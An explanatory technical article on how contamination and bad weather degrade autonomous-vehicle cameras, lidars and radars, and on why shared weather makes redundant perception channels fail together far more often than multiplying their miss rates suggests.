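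Unlike fog, a dirty surface removes the same share of the signal at every distance. If it lets through a fraction *t*, an echo crosses it twice and keeps *t*² of its strength. Lidar echoes weaken with the square of distance and radar echoes with the fourth power, so a clear-air range *R*₀ shrinks to

*R* = *tR*₀ for lidar, and *R* = √*t* *R*₀ for radar.

A window that passes half the light halves a lidar's range, whereas a radar's range halves only when its cover removes three-quarters of the signal, or 6 dB.

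The effects of dirt and weather also combine. In the thick fog that cuts a 120-metre lidar's range to 26 metres, a dirty window that passes only half the light cuts it to 19 metres, which is too short for a vehicle to stop from 50 km/h.

### Cameras and lidars

A raindrop on glass is a small, strong lens. It bends light from the scene into a shrunken, upside-down image a few millimetres away, which a camera focused on distant objects records as a blur. In an example from *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), one large drop on the lens badly disrupted both object detection and the labelling of individual pixels.

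Mud blocks light instead of bending it, and even a small spot can hide a large area. If a camera has a lens opening 1 millimetre wide and there is a 3-millimetre spot on the glass 3 centimetres in front of it, the spot completely hides a strip about 3.3 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, and dims a strip twice that width. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) distinguishes mud, which dries and keeps its place in the image, from water and foam, which move. Dried mud therefore blocks the view in the same directions in every frame, while a pedestrian hidden by a sliding drop may reappear a moment later.

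A second camera provides some redundancy against scattered spots, which rarely hide the same pedestrian from both cameras. If spots cover 10% of each view at random, only about 1% of directions are hidden from both. Condensation can obscure both views at once because it often covers the whole pane. It forms when glass cools below the dew point of the air beside it, and its fine droplets scatter light as fog does. Wipers cannot reach it on the inside of a windscreen.

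Road spray leaves water, oil and grit on lenses and sensor covers. On salted roads, the spray dries to a white crust that glows when low sun or oncoming headlights shine on it. Insects leave opaque spots that plain water may not remove. Frost scatters light, uneven clear ice bends it, and packed snow blocks it.

All of these can affect a lidar window too, although a smooth film of clean water does little harm. Hassen (2006), in *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors*, a thesis written at the supplier Bosch, attributes this to water's transparency at optical wavelengths. That explanation fits lidars at 0.905 micrometres better than those at 1.55, where water absorbs noticeably more. Drops are less predictable, and a single one can deflect all of a beam a few millimetres across. Grant (2022), in *Seeing in the rain*, quotes an executive of the lidar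 maker Ouster who says that drops on the sensor do not obscure its signal, which may be true of a wide beam.

Mud is much worse. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes tests by the carmaker Hyundai, whose engineers drove a car through muddy puddles in Nevada. After one day, the front lidar detected almost nothing. They then smeared mud on a lidar until it matched that condition and pointed it at a 1.5-metre square board only 5 metres away. The number of points on the board fell by up to 99.9%, and the strength of the remaining echoes by up to 95.1%. These figures are for a completely covered sensor, so they don't show how quickly performance falls as mud builds up on the window.

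### Why a wet cover can defeat a radar

Radar works well in rainy air partly because the air contains so little water. Rain of 25 mm/h delivers about 7 grams of water per square metre each second, and its drops fall at about 7 metres per second, so each cubic metre of air holds about 1 gram. Fifty metres of this air contains as much water as a film 0.05 millimetres thick, and the radar wave passes through the gaps between the drops.

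A continuous film has no gaps. It reflects part of the wave at its surface and absorbs much of the rest, because water molecules are electrically lopsided and try to turn with the wave's rapidly changing field, which converts its energy to heat. Ehrnsperger, Siart and colleagues (2019), in *Signal degradation through sediments on safety-critical radar sensors*, modelled the loss and checked the model against radar hardware. For a film thicker than 0.4 millimetres, the one-way loss at 77 gigahertz is roughly

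*L* = 14.8 + 28.4(*d* − 0.4) dB

where *d* is the thickness in millimetres. A film of 0.4 millimetres thus costs as much signal as 1.3 kilometres of rain at 25 mm/h. Hassen's figure of 30 dB per millimetre is close to the slope of this formula.

In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) measured how radar signal loss changes as mud dries. They spread a 2-millimetre layer of mud on a plastic plate, sent a radar signal through it, and repeated the measurement after 5 and 10 minutes in an oven at 42 °C. For a radar that can detect a pedestrian at 100 metres with a clean cover, the table shows the range that remains after these and other losses.

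| Layer on the radar cover | One-way loss | Remaining range | Source of the loss figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, 0.5 mm | 2 dB | 79 m | Hassen |
| Dry dust, at its thickest | 3 dB | 71 m | Kang and colleagues |
| Mud after 10 minutes' drying | 1.0 dB | 89 m | Kang and colleagues |
| Mud after 5 minutes' drying | 6.7 dB | 46 m | Kang and colleagues |
| Fresh wet mud | 16.1 dB | 16 m | Kang and colleagues |
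| Water film, 0.4 mm | 14.8 dB | 18 m | Ehrnsperger and colleagues |
| Water film, 1 mm | 31.8 dB | 3 m | Ehrnsperger and colleagues |

The mud figures are uncertain. When Kang and colleagues placed the plate in front of a complete radar, the echo from a simulated target fell by 16.5 dB, although the signal should have lost about 16 dB in each direction, or 32 dB in total. If the smaller loss is correct, the radar would have a range of 39 metres instead of 16. Water runs off an upright bumper, so a thick film needs a steady supply of spray. Kang and colleagues expect moist dust to cling to a vertical cover better than water alone.

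Snow affects radar mainly through the liquid water in it. Ehrnsperger and colleagues consider the effect of dry snow negligible but call centimetres of snow on the cover a serious limitation. One centimetre of wet snow that is 5% liquid by volume holds as much water as a film half a millimetre thick. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports no effect from an ice cover, and Hassen reports only a small one. When the ice melts, the water weakens the signal far more than the ice did, so a heater can briefly make a radar perform worse, until the water drains away.

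Dissolved salt makes little difference, since Hassen finds that salty and pure water behave alike above about 30 gigahertz. Water can also act as a lens and focus the radar beam in the wrong direction. The radar then still receives echoes but may place objects at the wrong angle.

### Mounting and shared exposure

The example vehicle's two cameras are behind the same windscreen, so condensation, salt crust or a worn wiper blade can affect both. Moving one camera to the other side of the windscreen protects against a single splash but not these shared problems. Putting it behind a separate window with its own heater removes the shared glass, though the same spray may still hit both windows.

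In autumn 2021, the American motoring association AAA tested how water on the windscreen affects production cars. Its engineers mounted a water jet on the roof and aimed it at the glass in front of the camera, so the air ahead stayed clear. Grant reports that the cars struck a stationary dummy vehicle in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and that lane keeping failed in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned the driver that performance had dropped. Grant gives no failure rates for dry runs, so it is unclear how many of the failures the water caused. AAA's engineers also point out that a wiper blade can briefly make a car lose track of the lane markings.

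A lidar usually cannot sit behind the wiped windscreen with the cameras, because windscreens that filter ultraviolet light do not suit it. Its separate window makes it somewhat independent of the cameras but needs its own cleaning. Mounting the lidar on the roof keeps it above most of the spray, which is heaviest near the road. Cameras in the same roof pod would also avoid most of the spray, but snow sliding over the pod or a failed pod heater could then disable the cameras and lidar together.

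The bumper radar gets the most slush and mud because it sits low. The other forward-facing sensors sit higher and may stay usable in light spray that covers the radar. Heavy spray from a lorry can reach all of these sensors because they face forwards. Side and rear sensors may stay cleaner then, but they cannot replace the forward-facing ones because they do not cover the road ahead.

### Cleaning systems and their shared parts

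A windscreen wiper removes water and loose dirt but can smear mud or salt across the cameras' view. A washer loosens dried dirt, and an air jet blows off drops without using fluid but does little against a dry crust. Heaters prevent condensation and melt ice. On a radar, however, the metal in an ordinary heater weakens the signal. *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* describes a patterned metal layer intended to avoid this problem.

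*SoildNet* (2019) describes a camera washer that sprays warm water from a separate tank, which someone has to refill. If the same tank also supplies the lidar washer, an empty tank leaves both sensors dirty. A salted road dirties every sensor at once, so the washers all need water at the same time. For example, three nozzles that each use 25 millilitres a minute on a salted motorway would empty a four-litre tank in about 53 minutes, leaving the vehicle with no working washers while salt is still dirtying its sensors.

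Two tanks do not solve the problem if one pump feeds both circuits or one controller opens all the valves. Even a controller that works as designed can cover both cameras and the lidar with water and foam if it washes them at the same moment, so it should clean redundant sensors in turn. Separate heaters do not help when each sensor collects more ice than its heater can melt, as happened to the three probes on flight 447.

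*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies dirt on a sensor as an environmental fault and uses the term "synergistic faults" for combinations of different causes. A blocked washer nozzle on a salted road is one example. The blocked nozzle does no harm on a clean road, and a working washer could remove the salt, so someone who analyzes each problem separately may accept both.

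### What operators do

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published more about sensor cleaning than most operators. *A Fog Blog* (Waymo, 2021) lists water-repellent films, bodywork that guides the airflow around the sensors, pulsed air jets and wipers. This variety helps because the films and airflow keep working when a pump or controller fails. According to Waymo (2024), each sensor has protection against conditions ranging from insects in Texas to frost because the vehicles spend long periods outdoors unattended. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) also lists heating elements, which help the vehicles stay in service without pulling over.

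Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’*. There are fewer surfaces to clean, but dirt on any one of them may obscure more of the view. When a camera's view is limited, the system relies on lidar and radar (Waymo, 2026). This is reasonable if mud hits one camera, but in heavy motorway spray it works only if the other sensors stay clean enough. The company's announcement includes no measurements with all three sensor types dirty at once, and no details of which tanks, pumps or controllers the sensors share.

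Waymo (2020) reports testing single modules and complete systems in conditions such as salted roads and dirt storms. By 2025, the company was also using a snow chamber, closed courses and winter drives in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Grant that it combines weather chambers and wind tunnels with airflow simulations that predict where rain and snow will collect on the vehicle. Unlike bench tests of a single sensor, wind tunnel tests can show which surfaces get wet together, but they are less able to reproduce a day's build-up of dried salt and insects.

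How much dirt appears to harm a sensor also depends on what is measured. Stowe and colleagues mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on one vehicle and tested them with imitation scratches, tree sap and road grime as the vehicle followed a target car. Road grime sharply reduced range and the number of points, but in some runs a degraded sensor's measurements became less uncertain. The researchers think the layer filtered out weak signals and left only the strongest ones from the car. A pedestrian's radar echo is weak, so a dirty sensor could score better on accuracy for cars while failing to detect pedestrians.

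### Questions to ask of a sensor layout

1. Which sensors look through the same piece of glass, and which face the same spray?
2. After an hour behind a lorry on a wet, salted road, at what distance can each sensor still detect a pedestrian if nobody has cleaned any of them by hand?
3. Which tank, pump, power supply and controller does each cleaner need, and which sensors remain usable if any one of these fails?
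4. How long does the fluid last at the highest washing rate, and what does the vehicle do before it runs out?
5. Can the controller wash, wipe or heat two redundant sensors at the same moment?
6. Can each heater keep up with the worst icing in the operational design domain, and how much range does the radar lose while the ice melts?
7. Did the tests include wet mud, thawing snow, dried salt and insects as well as clean water? For lidar, *Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers* offers a wider starting list of dew, dirt, foam, water and oil.
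8. Who removes dirt that the cleaning system cannot, and how soon after it appears?

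## How camera networks lose accuracy together

Even with clean glass, the example vehicle's two cameras are not independent, because both photograph the same fog or dark road. If one camera's network misses a pedestrian in a murky image, there is only limited evidence that the other's will find them. Nearly every camera network that researchers have tested loses accuracy in darkness and snow, though by very different amounts, and networks of different designs still share many of their errors.

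### From a poor image to a missed object

The first layers of a detection network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which mark the edges of objects. Later layers assemble edges into shapes such as a leg or a wheel, and the last layers turn shapes into boxes and scores. In the earlier fog example, a dark coat 50 metres away kept only a twentieth of its clear-air contrast, so the first layer's response to the edge of the coat also shrinks about twentyfold and may be no stronger than its response to noise. In the dark, noise creates false edges. In a saturated patch, edges disappear because all the pixels have the same value.

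Training adds a second problem. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that large driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes. A network that has learned to rely on strong edges can miss a pedestrian whom a person would still see in the same image. This matters for redundancy because two networks trained on different images need not share the same weakness.

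When conditions worsen, detectors usually miss objects rather than raise false alarms. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for small drones in the sky. As the fog thickened, the share of drones they found fell much more sharply than the share of their detections that were correct. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a score threshold set on clear days to allow 20% misses led to 28–36% misses at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

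A detector's confidence scores can also stop matching its accuracy. A well-calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when its score is 0.8, and calibration error measures the average gap between score and accuracy. Mahin and colleagues found that this error rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night for the DETR detector. For three YOLO detectors it stayed at about 0.01 to 0.02 in all conditions, so bad weather does not always worsen calibration. But *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that calibration covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so it leaves out missed vehicles. The paper also shows a night image in which a detector labelled a train as a bus with a score of 0.999.

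### Thirty models in simulated weather

In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) examined how much such losses vary from one network to another. They tested 30 camera-only models and three detectors that add lidar. Most of the camera-only models were bird's-eye-view detectors, which combine the images from all the cameras around a car and place each object on a map seen from above.

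The images came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras. Software altered about 36,000 of them in eight ways, at three strengths each. Four of the alterations imitate fog, snow, excessive brightness and darkness, and the rest imitate faults such as blur or a missing camera. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines mean average precision (mAP) with errors in each object's position, size, direction and speed.

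Xie and colleagues give results by condition for 22 of the detectors. The table shows how much of a detector's clean-image score remained under each condition, averaged over the condition's three strengths.

| Simulated condition | Average of 22 detectors | Worst detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive brightness | 79% | 54% | 96% |
| Fog | 77% | 55% | 93% |
| Darkness | 45% | 12% | 66% |
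| Snow | 35% | 14% | 59% |

All 22 detectors lost at least a third of their score in darkness and at least 40% in snow. The losses varied widely, and part of the variation followed the detectors' design. Ten of the detectors estimate the distance of every pixel before they place anything on the map. On average, these kept 34% of their score in darkness and 22% in snow, while the other twelve kept 54% and 46%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the estimated distances, which grew most in snow and darkness. Most of the ten also used smaller images and lacked the pre-training that most of the others had, so distance estimation may not be the only reason.

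Detectors that did better on clean images also did better on altered ones, averaged over all eight alterations. An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), found much the same for networks that classify photographs. The order can still change within a single condition. Sparse4D had the best clean score, 0.54 to DETR3D's 0.42, but in darkness it scored 0.25 to DETR3D's 0.28. The smaller version of a detector called BEVerse fell from 0.47 to 0.06 in darkness. A designer who chose it as the second network for its clean score would have almost no backup at night.

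The simulation has settings for the fog's thickness and smoothness but none for distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones. The 23% loss in simulated fog is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would detect a pedestrian 50 metres away in thick fog. The visible change in an image also does not predict the drop in scores. Blur barely altered the distribution of brightness values but cut scores heavily, while fog and brightening altered it more and lowered scores the least.

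### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Tests in simulated weather or darkness can underestimate or overestimate how much accuracy a detector loses in real conditions. Xie and colleagues trained the FCOS3D detector on daytime images only and tested it on real night images from the same collection. Its score fell from 0.39 to 0.09, and its mAP from 0.30 to 0.016. It kept 22% of its daytime score, about half the average share that detectors in the main benchmark kept in simulated darkness, although those detectors had some night scenes in their training data. A detector trained in dry weather kept 83% of its score in real rain.

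A simulation can also be too harsh. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that search for people from the air, the detectors found no one in simulated low light. It is unclear whether the dimming, the added noise or the blue tint caused this. The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested on real night-time street images still found 25–39% of pedestrians.

Those five were the three YOLO detectors, DETR and an older design, Faster R-CNN. Mahin and colleagues trained them on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on 3,134 real bad-weather and night images from the ACDC dataset. The table gives the range of losses across the five, relative to their clear-day scores.

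| Real condition | Loss of mAP over four classes | Loss of average precision for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

All five detectors lost at least half their mAP at night, but those losses also include the effect of switching to a dataset with different roads and cameras. One YOLO detector scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days, which fog cannot explain. mAP weights buses and trucks as heavily as pedestrians, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 829 pedestrians, so the pedestrian column is more reliable. Mahin and colleagues give no visibility distance for the foggy images, so the small losses there may reflect thin fog or nearby objects.

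Pairs of day and night images taken from the same spot would separate the effect of darkness from the effect of a change in location. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides 9,538 such pairs, but they come from a closed test field and have labels only for cars.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that weather and time of day were only weakly related to the performance of most of the camera and lidar detectors it examined. This seems to contradict the findings above, but a correlation across a whole dataset can be weak even when every detector fails in a few severe scenes, because most of the images are easy.

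### An average loss is not a joint miss

The best case for a second camera network comes from Li, Cao and colleagues. They edited 7,481 road images to simulate 4,201 combinations of fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, then tested where three detectors still reached an F1 score of 0.65. The F1 score falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms. YOLO11s reached 0.65 in 72% of the combinations, Faster R-CNN in 54% and RT-DETR in 12%. In the darkest setting, with fog limiting visibility to about 100 metres, only YOLO11s fell below 0.65, although it performed best on clean images.

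This is weak evidence of useful variety, because the three scores in that setting were close, at 0.643, 0.663 and 0.667. All the detectors had got worse, and the pass mark happened to lie between their scores. RT-DETR also scored only 0.699 on clean images, so a small loss was enough for it to fail. Li, Cao and colleagues do show that one network's limits are a poor guide to another's, but we cannot tell from their scores whether the networks missed the same vehicles.

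That gap matters because the same average loss is compatible with very different amounts of redundancy. At night, the best YOLO detector in the study by Mahin and colleagues missed 64% of pedestrians and Faster R-CNN missed 61%. Both would miss the same 25% of pedestrians if their misses overlapped as little as possible, 39% if the misses were independent, and 61% if they overlapped completely. On clear days the two detectors missed 45% and 41%, so they could have had no misses in common, which is impossible at the night rates. These percentages count every labelled pedestrian, including distant ones, so they are not the share that a car would hit.

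Finding where a pair of networks lies in that range requires comparing them object by object, which few studies do. The closest is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), in which Nagao and Machida used images from a driving simulator. They ran up to five different networks on the same camera's images, and one network on images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. They then measured the share of objects that every version got wrong, counting both false alarms and misses.

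| Number of versions | Different networks, same camera | Same network, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If the two networks had erred independently, their individual error rates imply that they would both have been wrong on at most about 3.4% of objects. The measured overlap was nearly three times that. Overlap varied with network design. Two networks from the YOLO family shared errors on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the most complementary pair. Nagao and Machida did not separate their results by weather, so the overlap in fog or at night could be larger.

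Other studies compare errors on whole images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, varied the training data, design and starting weights of their networks. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was about 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the networks always err together. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but only by making the individual networks worse. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different networks err on the same images more consistently than different people do.

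According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), changing the training data reduces shared errors more than changing the network's design. If that also holds for driving, the example vehicle would gain more from training camera B's network on different images than from giving it a different design. But none of these three studies involved driving scenes in bad weather. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares detections object by object, but between a camera and a lidar rather than two cameras.

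### What the remedies recover

The most direct remedy is to add artificial fog, snow and darkness to the training images. When Xie and colleagues did this for the BEVFormer detector, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.38 in simulated snow and from 0.25 to 0.36 in simulated darkness, with almost no change on clean images. But the test used the same kinds of artificial weather as the training. On real images, the method raised the score of another detector, FCOS3D, by only 0.01 in rain and from 0.09 to 0.12 at night, which is less than a third of its daytime score.

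Dehazing programs are designed to remove fog from an image before the detector processes it. *PhysDNet* (2026) describes one that recovered 55% of the detection performance lost to dense simulated fog, compared with 43% for the best competing method. But *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial images, found that two of them lowered detection scores by 3 to 8 points. *From Fog to Failure* (Kumar and Chadha, 2025) describes a system whose dehazing improved detection in fog but worsened it in clear images, so a vehicle would need a way to determine when to switch it off.

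Pouladi and colleagues found that training on foggy images gave more consistent improvement than restoring the images. Combining the two sometimes made tracking worse. In one video with heavy fog, a detector trained only on clear images had a drone-tracking accuracy of 0, which restoration raised to 0.64. When the same detector was trained on a half-foggy set, restoration lowered its accuracy from 0.58 to 0.11.

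**Domain adaptation** trains a network on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones, teaching it to produce similar internal signals for both. This saves the work of labelling objects in fog. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 method that raised mAP on simulated fog from 19% to 28%, and a 2023 method that raised it from 23% to 42%. The second result is close to the 46% of a network trained with labels for the foggy images. They also cite a recalibration method that nearly halved the error in a detector's scores in fog, although the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air.

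These methods mainly treat the network's unfamiliarity with bad weather, and they cannot restore what the camera never recorded. In the earlier fog example, the coat and its background at 100 metres differ by less than half of one brightness level on a camera that records 256 levels, so the camera usually gives them the same value. A dehazing network can then only fill the area with what its training makes likely, which may be an empty road.

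A camera with finer brightness steps would record the difference, but noise would still hide it in any single pixel. At 10,000 photons per pixel, random fluctuation is about two brightness levels. Averaging over many pixels or several images reduces the noise, and earlier images may show an object that the latest one does not. However, Xie and colleagues measured only a modest gain from using more past images. In simulated darkness, one detector kept 58% of its score with a long sequence of past images, while a version with a short sequence kept 52%.

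Better sensors, such as a camera with a larger lens or the gated and thermal cameras described earlier, can add information instead of reconstructing it. But two identical improved cameras still share a limit, because as fog thickens, a pedestrian fades from both images at almost the same distance.

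## Calculating how much redundancy shared weather removes

When two channels face the same weather, the risk that both fail can be many times higher than the product of their failure rates. If each of two cameras misses one object in a thousand, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001). Hardware engineers have long multiplied failure rates in this way, and the method works for parts that wear out separately.

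### The multiplication argument

Weast (2020), writing for the chipmaker Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, applies this reasoning to automated vehicles. Weast proposes two perception subsystems, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each fails with probability *p*, both fail together with probability *p*². Two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would then fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times Weast's goal of 10 million.

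With this design, a car whose camera lens is covered in mud can still drive on radar and lidar alone, which makes it safer than a car whose software needs all three sensors. But the multiplication is valid only if the two subsystems are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other has failed. Weast infers this independence from the subsystems' separate hardware and software, which do not guarantee it.

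Suppose instead that both subsystems fail only in bad weather, which makes up 1% of driving hours. A subsystem that fails once in 10,000 hours then fails once in every 100 hours of bad weather. Even if the two fail independently during bad weather, both fail in one of every 10,000 bad-weather hours, or once in a million hours overall. That is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest, and ten times too often for Weast's goal.

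### Averaging over the weather

The correct calculation treats each kind of weather separately. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of objects that the vehicle meets in weather *w*, and let *p*_A(*w*) and *p*_B(*w*) be the shares of those objects that channels A and B miss. Channel A's overall miss rate is a weighted average:

*P*(A) = Σ *P*(*w*) *p*_A(*w*)

If the two channels miss objects independently within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is

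*P*(A and B) = Σ *P*(*w*) *p*_A(*w*) *p*_B(*w*)

This is the average of a product, whereas the multiplication argument uses the product of two averages. Statisticians call the difference the covariance, so

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A)*P*(B) + Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B)

The covariance is positive if the same weather makes both channels worse. It can be negative if one channel improves in conditions that harm the other. It is zero if weather leaves either channel's miss rate unchanged, and this is the only case in which it is safe to multiply the two miss rates without further checks.

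With only two kinds of weather, fog and clear air, the covariance has a simple form. If *q* is the share of objects met in fog, and Δ is the increase in a channel's miss rate from clear air to fog, then

Cov = *q*(1 − *q*) Δ_A Δ_B

A backup channel is therefore most useful if its Δ is small, even if its miss rate is fairly high.

#### Where the formula comes from

Software engineers met this problem first. To protect against programming errors, a computer can run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) calculates how often such versions fail together. It assigns each input the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. For two versions chosen at random, the probability that both fail is the square of the average proportion plus the variance of the proportion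 across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee's simplest example uses two coins and two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The effect is much larger in another of their examples, in which a single software version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the dependence that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, a vote needs seventeen versions to fail that rarely.

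Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so a covariance replaces the variance. They showed that such versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a 1980s experiment that tested the independence assumption. The experimenters ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Even so, groups of three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities would have overstated this improvement.

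When Eckhardt and Lee's model is applied to a vehicle, weather takes the place of the software's input. In the model, two versions of a program fail independently on any given input because they come from separate random draws. But nothing similar guarantees that two cameras miss objects independently in fog.

### A worked example

The miss rates in this example are invented. Fog is present for 1% of driving, and objects appear equally often in fog and in clear air. The radar is the worst sensor in clear air, but fog hardly affects it.

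| Channel | Misses in clear air | Misses in fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each camera | 0.1% | 50% | 0.60% |
| Lidar | 0.1% | 30% | 0.40% |
| Radar | 1% | 1.2% | 1.00% |

Of a million objects, the vehicle meets 990,000 in clear air and 10,000 in fog. Each camera misses 990 in clear air and 5,000 in fog, or 5,990 in all. If we multiply the two cameras' overall miss rates, we expect both to miss the same 36 objects. But they both miss about one object in clear air and 2,500 in fog. The true joint miss rate is 0.25%, about 70 times the predicted 0.0036%.

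A miss by camera A is evidence of fog. It raises the probability that the vehicle is in fog from 1% to 83%, which raises the probability that camera B misses the same object from 0.6% to 42%.

The next table compares three possible pairs. Its last column shows the worst case, in which the two channels' misses overlap as much as possible within each kind of weather.

| Pair | Multiplication | Calculated by weather | Worst case |
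|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 0.0036% | 0.25% | 0.60% |
| Camera and lidar | 0.0024% | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| Camera and radar | 0.0060% | 0.0070% | 0.11% |

Multiplying overall miss rates ranks the pairs in the wrong order, making the lidar look like the best partner for a camera and the radar the worst. Calculating misses separately for each kind of weather shows that the camera and radar together miss about a twentieth as many objects as the camera and lidar. Even a radar that missed a quarter of all objects in every kind of weather would be as good a partner for the camera as this lidar.

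Littlewood and Miller's work allows for the same reversal in software. Littlewood and colleagues explain that two methods that are each worse than the best available can produce a better pair if their weaknesses differ enough. They also warn that a very different second version can be so unreliable that a second version of the first kind would have been better.

Extra sensors help less than you would expect from multiplying miss rates if they share the same weakness to weather. Adding the lidar to the two cameras cuts the joint misses from about 2,500 per million objects to 750, while adding the radar instead cuts them to 30. All four channels together miss nine objects per million, about 6,000 times the 0.0014 per million obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. These figures also assume that the vehicle responds to a detection by any one channel, and whether it does depends on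 the fusion stage.

### What the formula leaves out

#### Dependence within one kind of weather

Fog varies in thickness. Suppose that half of the objects in fog are in thin fog, where each camera misses 5%, and the other half are in thick fog, where each misses 95%. Each camera still misses 50% of the objects in fog, but the two cameras now miss 45% of them together instead of 25%. The overall joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to 0.45%.

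An analyst can divide fog into narrower bands of visibility, but each band then needs its own test data. Littlewood and colleagues show that if every possible input is its own class, the formula is exact without assuming independence, because each version either fails or succeeds on that input. Nobody can collect that much information, so testers use broader classes and leave some dependence inside them.

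Some of that dependence has nothing to do with weather. *Methodology for a Statistical Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) tested two camera and two lidar detectors on nuScenes, the public driving dataset described earlier, and measured how strongly various factors were related to missed objects. In all four detectors, the strongest relationships were with the object's size and the direction it faced.

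Posture also affected detection. The lidar detectors found 95–96% of moving pedestrians but only 67–68% of those sitting or lying down, while the camera detectors found 80–82% and 73–74% respectively. A person lying in the road is therefore harder for both types of sensor to detect, whatever the weather.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much this adds. Multiplying the overall miss rates of the camera detector FCOS3D and the lidar detector Megvii predicts that about 1.3% of pedestrians would be missed by both. Calculating separately for each posture gives about 1.5%. Posture alone has a small effect, but it would add to the effects of size, distance and anything else that makes an object hard to detect.

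Night and rain again had little effect. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest this may be because the recorded rain was light. Their results are therefore better evidence about objects that are hard to perceive than about bad weather. Kuznietsov and colleagues also mention an earlier analysis that found hazards common to cameras and lidar, such as the reflectivity and transparency of objects.

This kind of dependence could matter most for the camera and radar. In the worked example, their joint miss rate is 0.007% if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, but 0.11% in the worst case. Most of that increase comes from clear air, where, for instance, a pedestrian beside a parked car may be partly hidden from the camera and merge with the car in the radar data.

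#### Consecutive frames

A miss in one frame rarely matters if the camera detects the object in the next. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, therefore count runs of errors. They multiply the rate at which errors begin by the probability that a second error follows the first, then by the probability that a third follows the second, and so on.

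If a camera misses a pedestrian in half of all foggy frames and the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in ten frames in a row (half a second at 20 frames per second) only about 0.1% of the time. But a pedestrian who is invisible in one foggy frame will usually be invisible in the next, so the true figure could be close to 50%. An analyst should therefore count a miss only when a channel fails to detect an object in time for the vehicle to stop, and calculate the joint miss rate from those misses.

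#### Where and when the vehicle drives

The worked example uses an average of 1% fog across all driving, but some roads have much more. On a valley road where fog fills 10% of driving, the two cameras would jointly miss 2.5% of objects, ten times the average. Multiplying their separate miss rates would give 0.26%, which is too low by a factor of about ten, compared with 70 in the worked example. Because the error depends on how common fog is, an analyst cannot correct for shared weather with one standard factor. During fog, the two cameras jointly miss 25% of objects, a hundred times the fleet-wide average, so that average greatly understates the risk to people on the road at that time.

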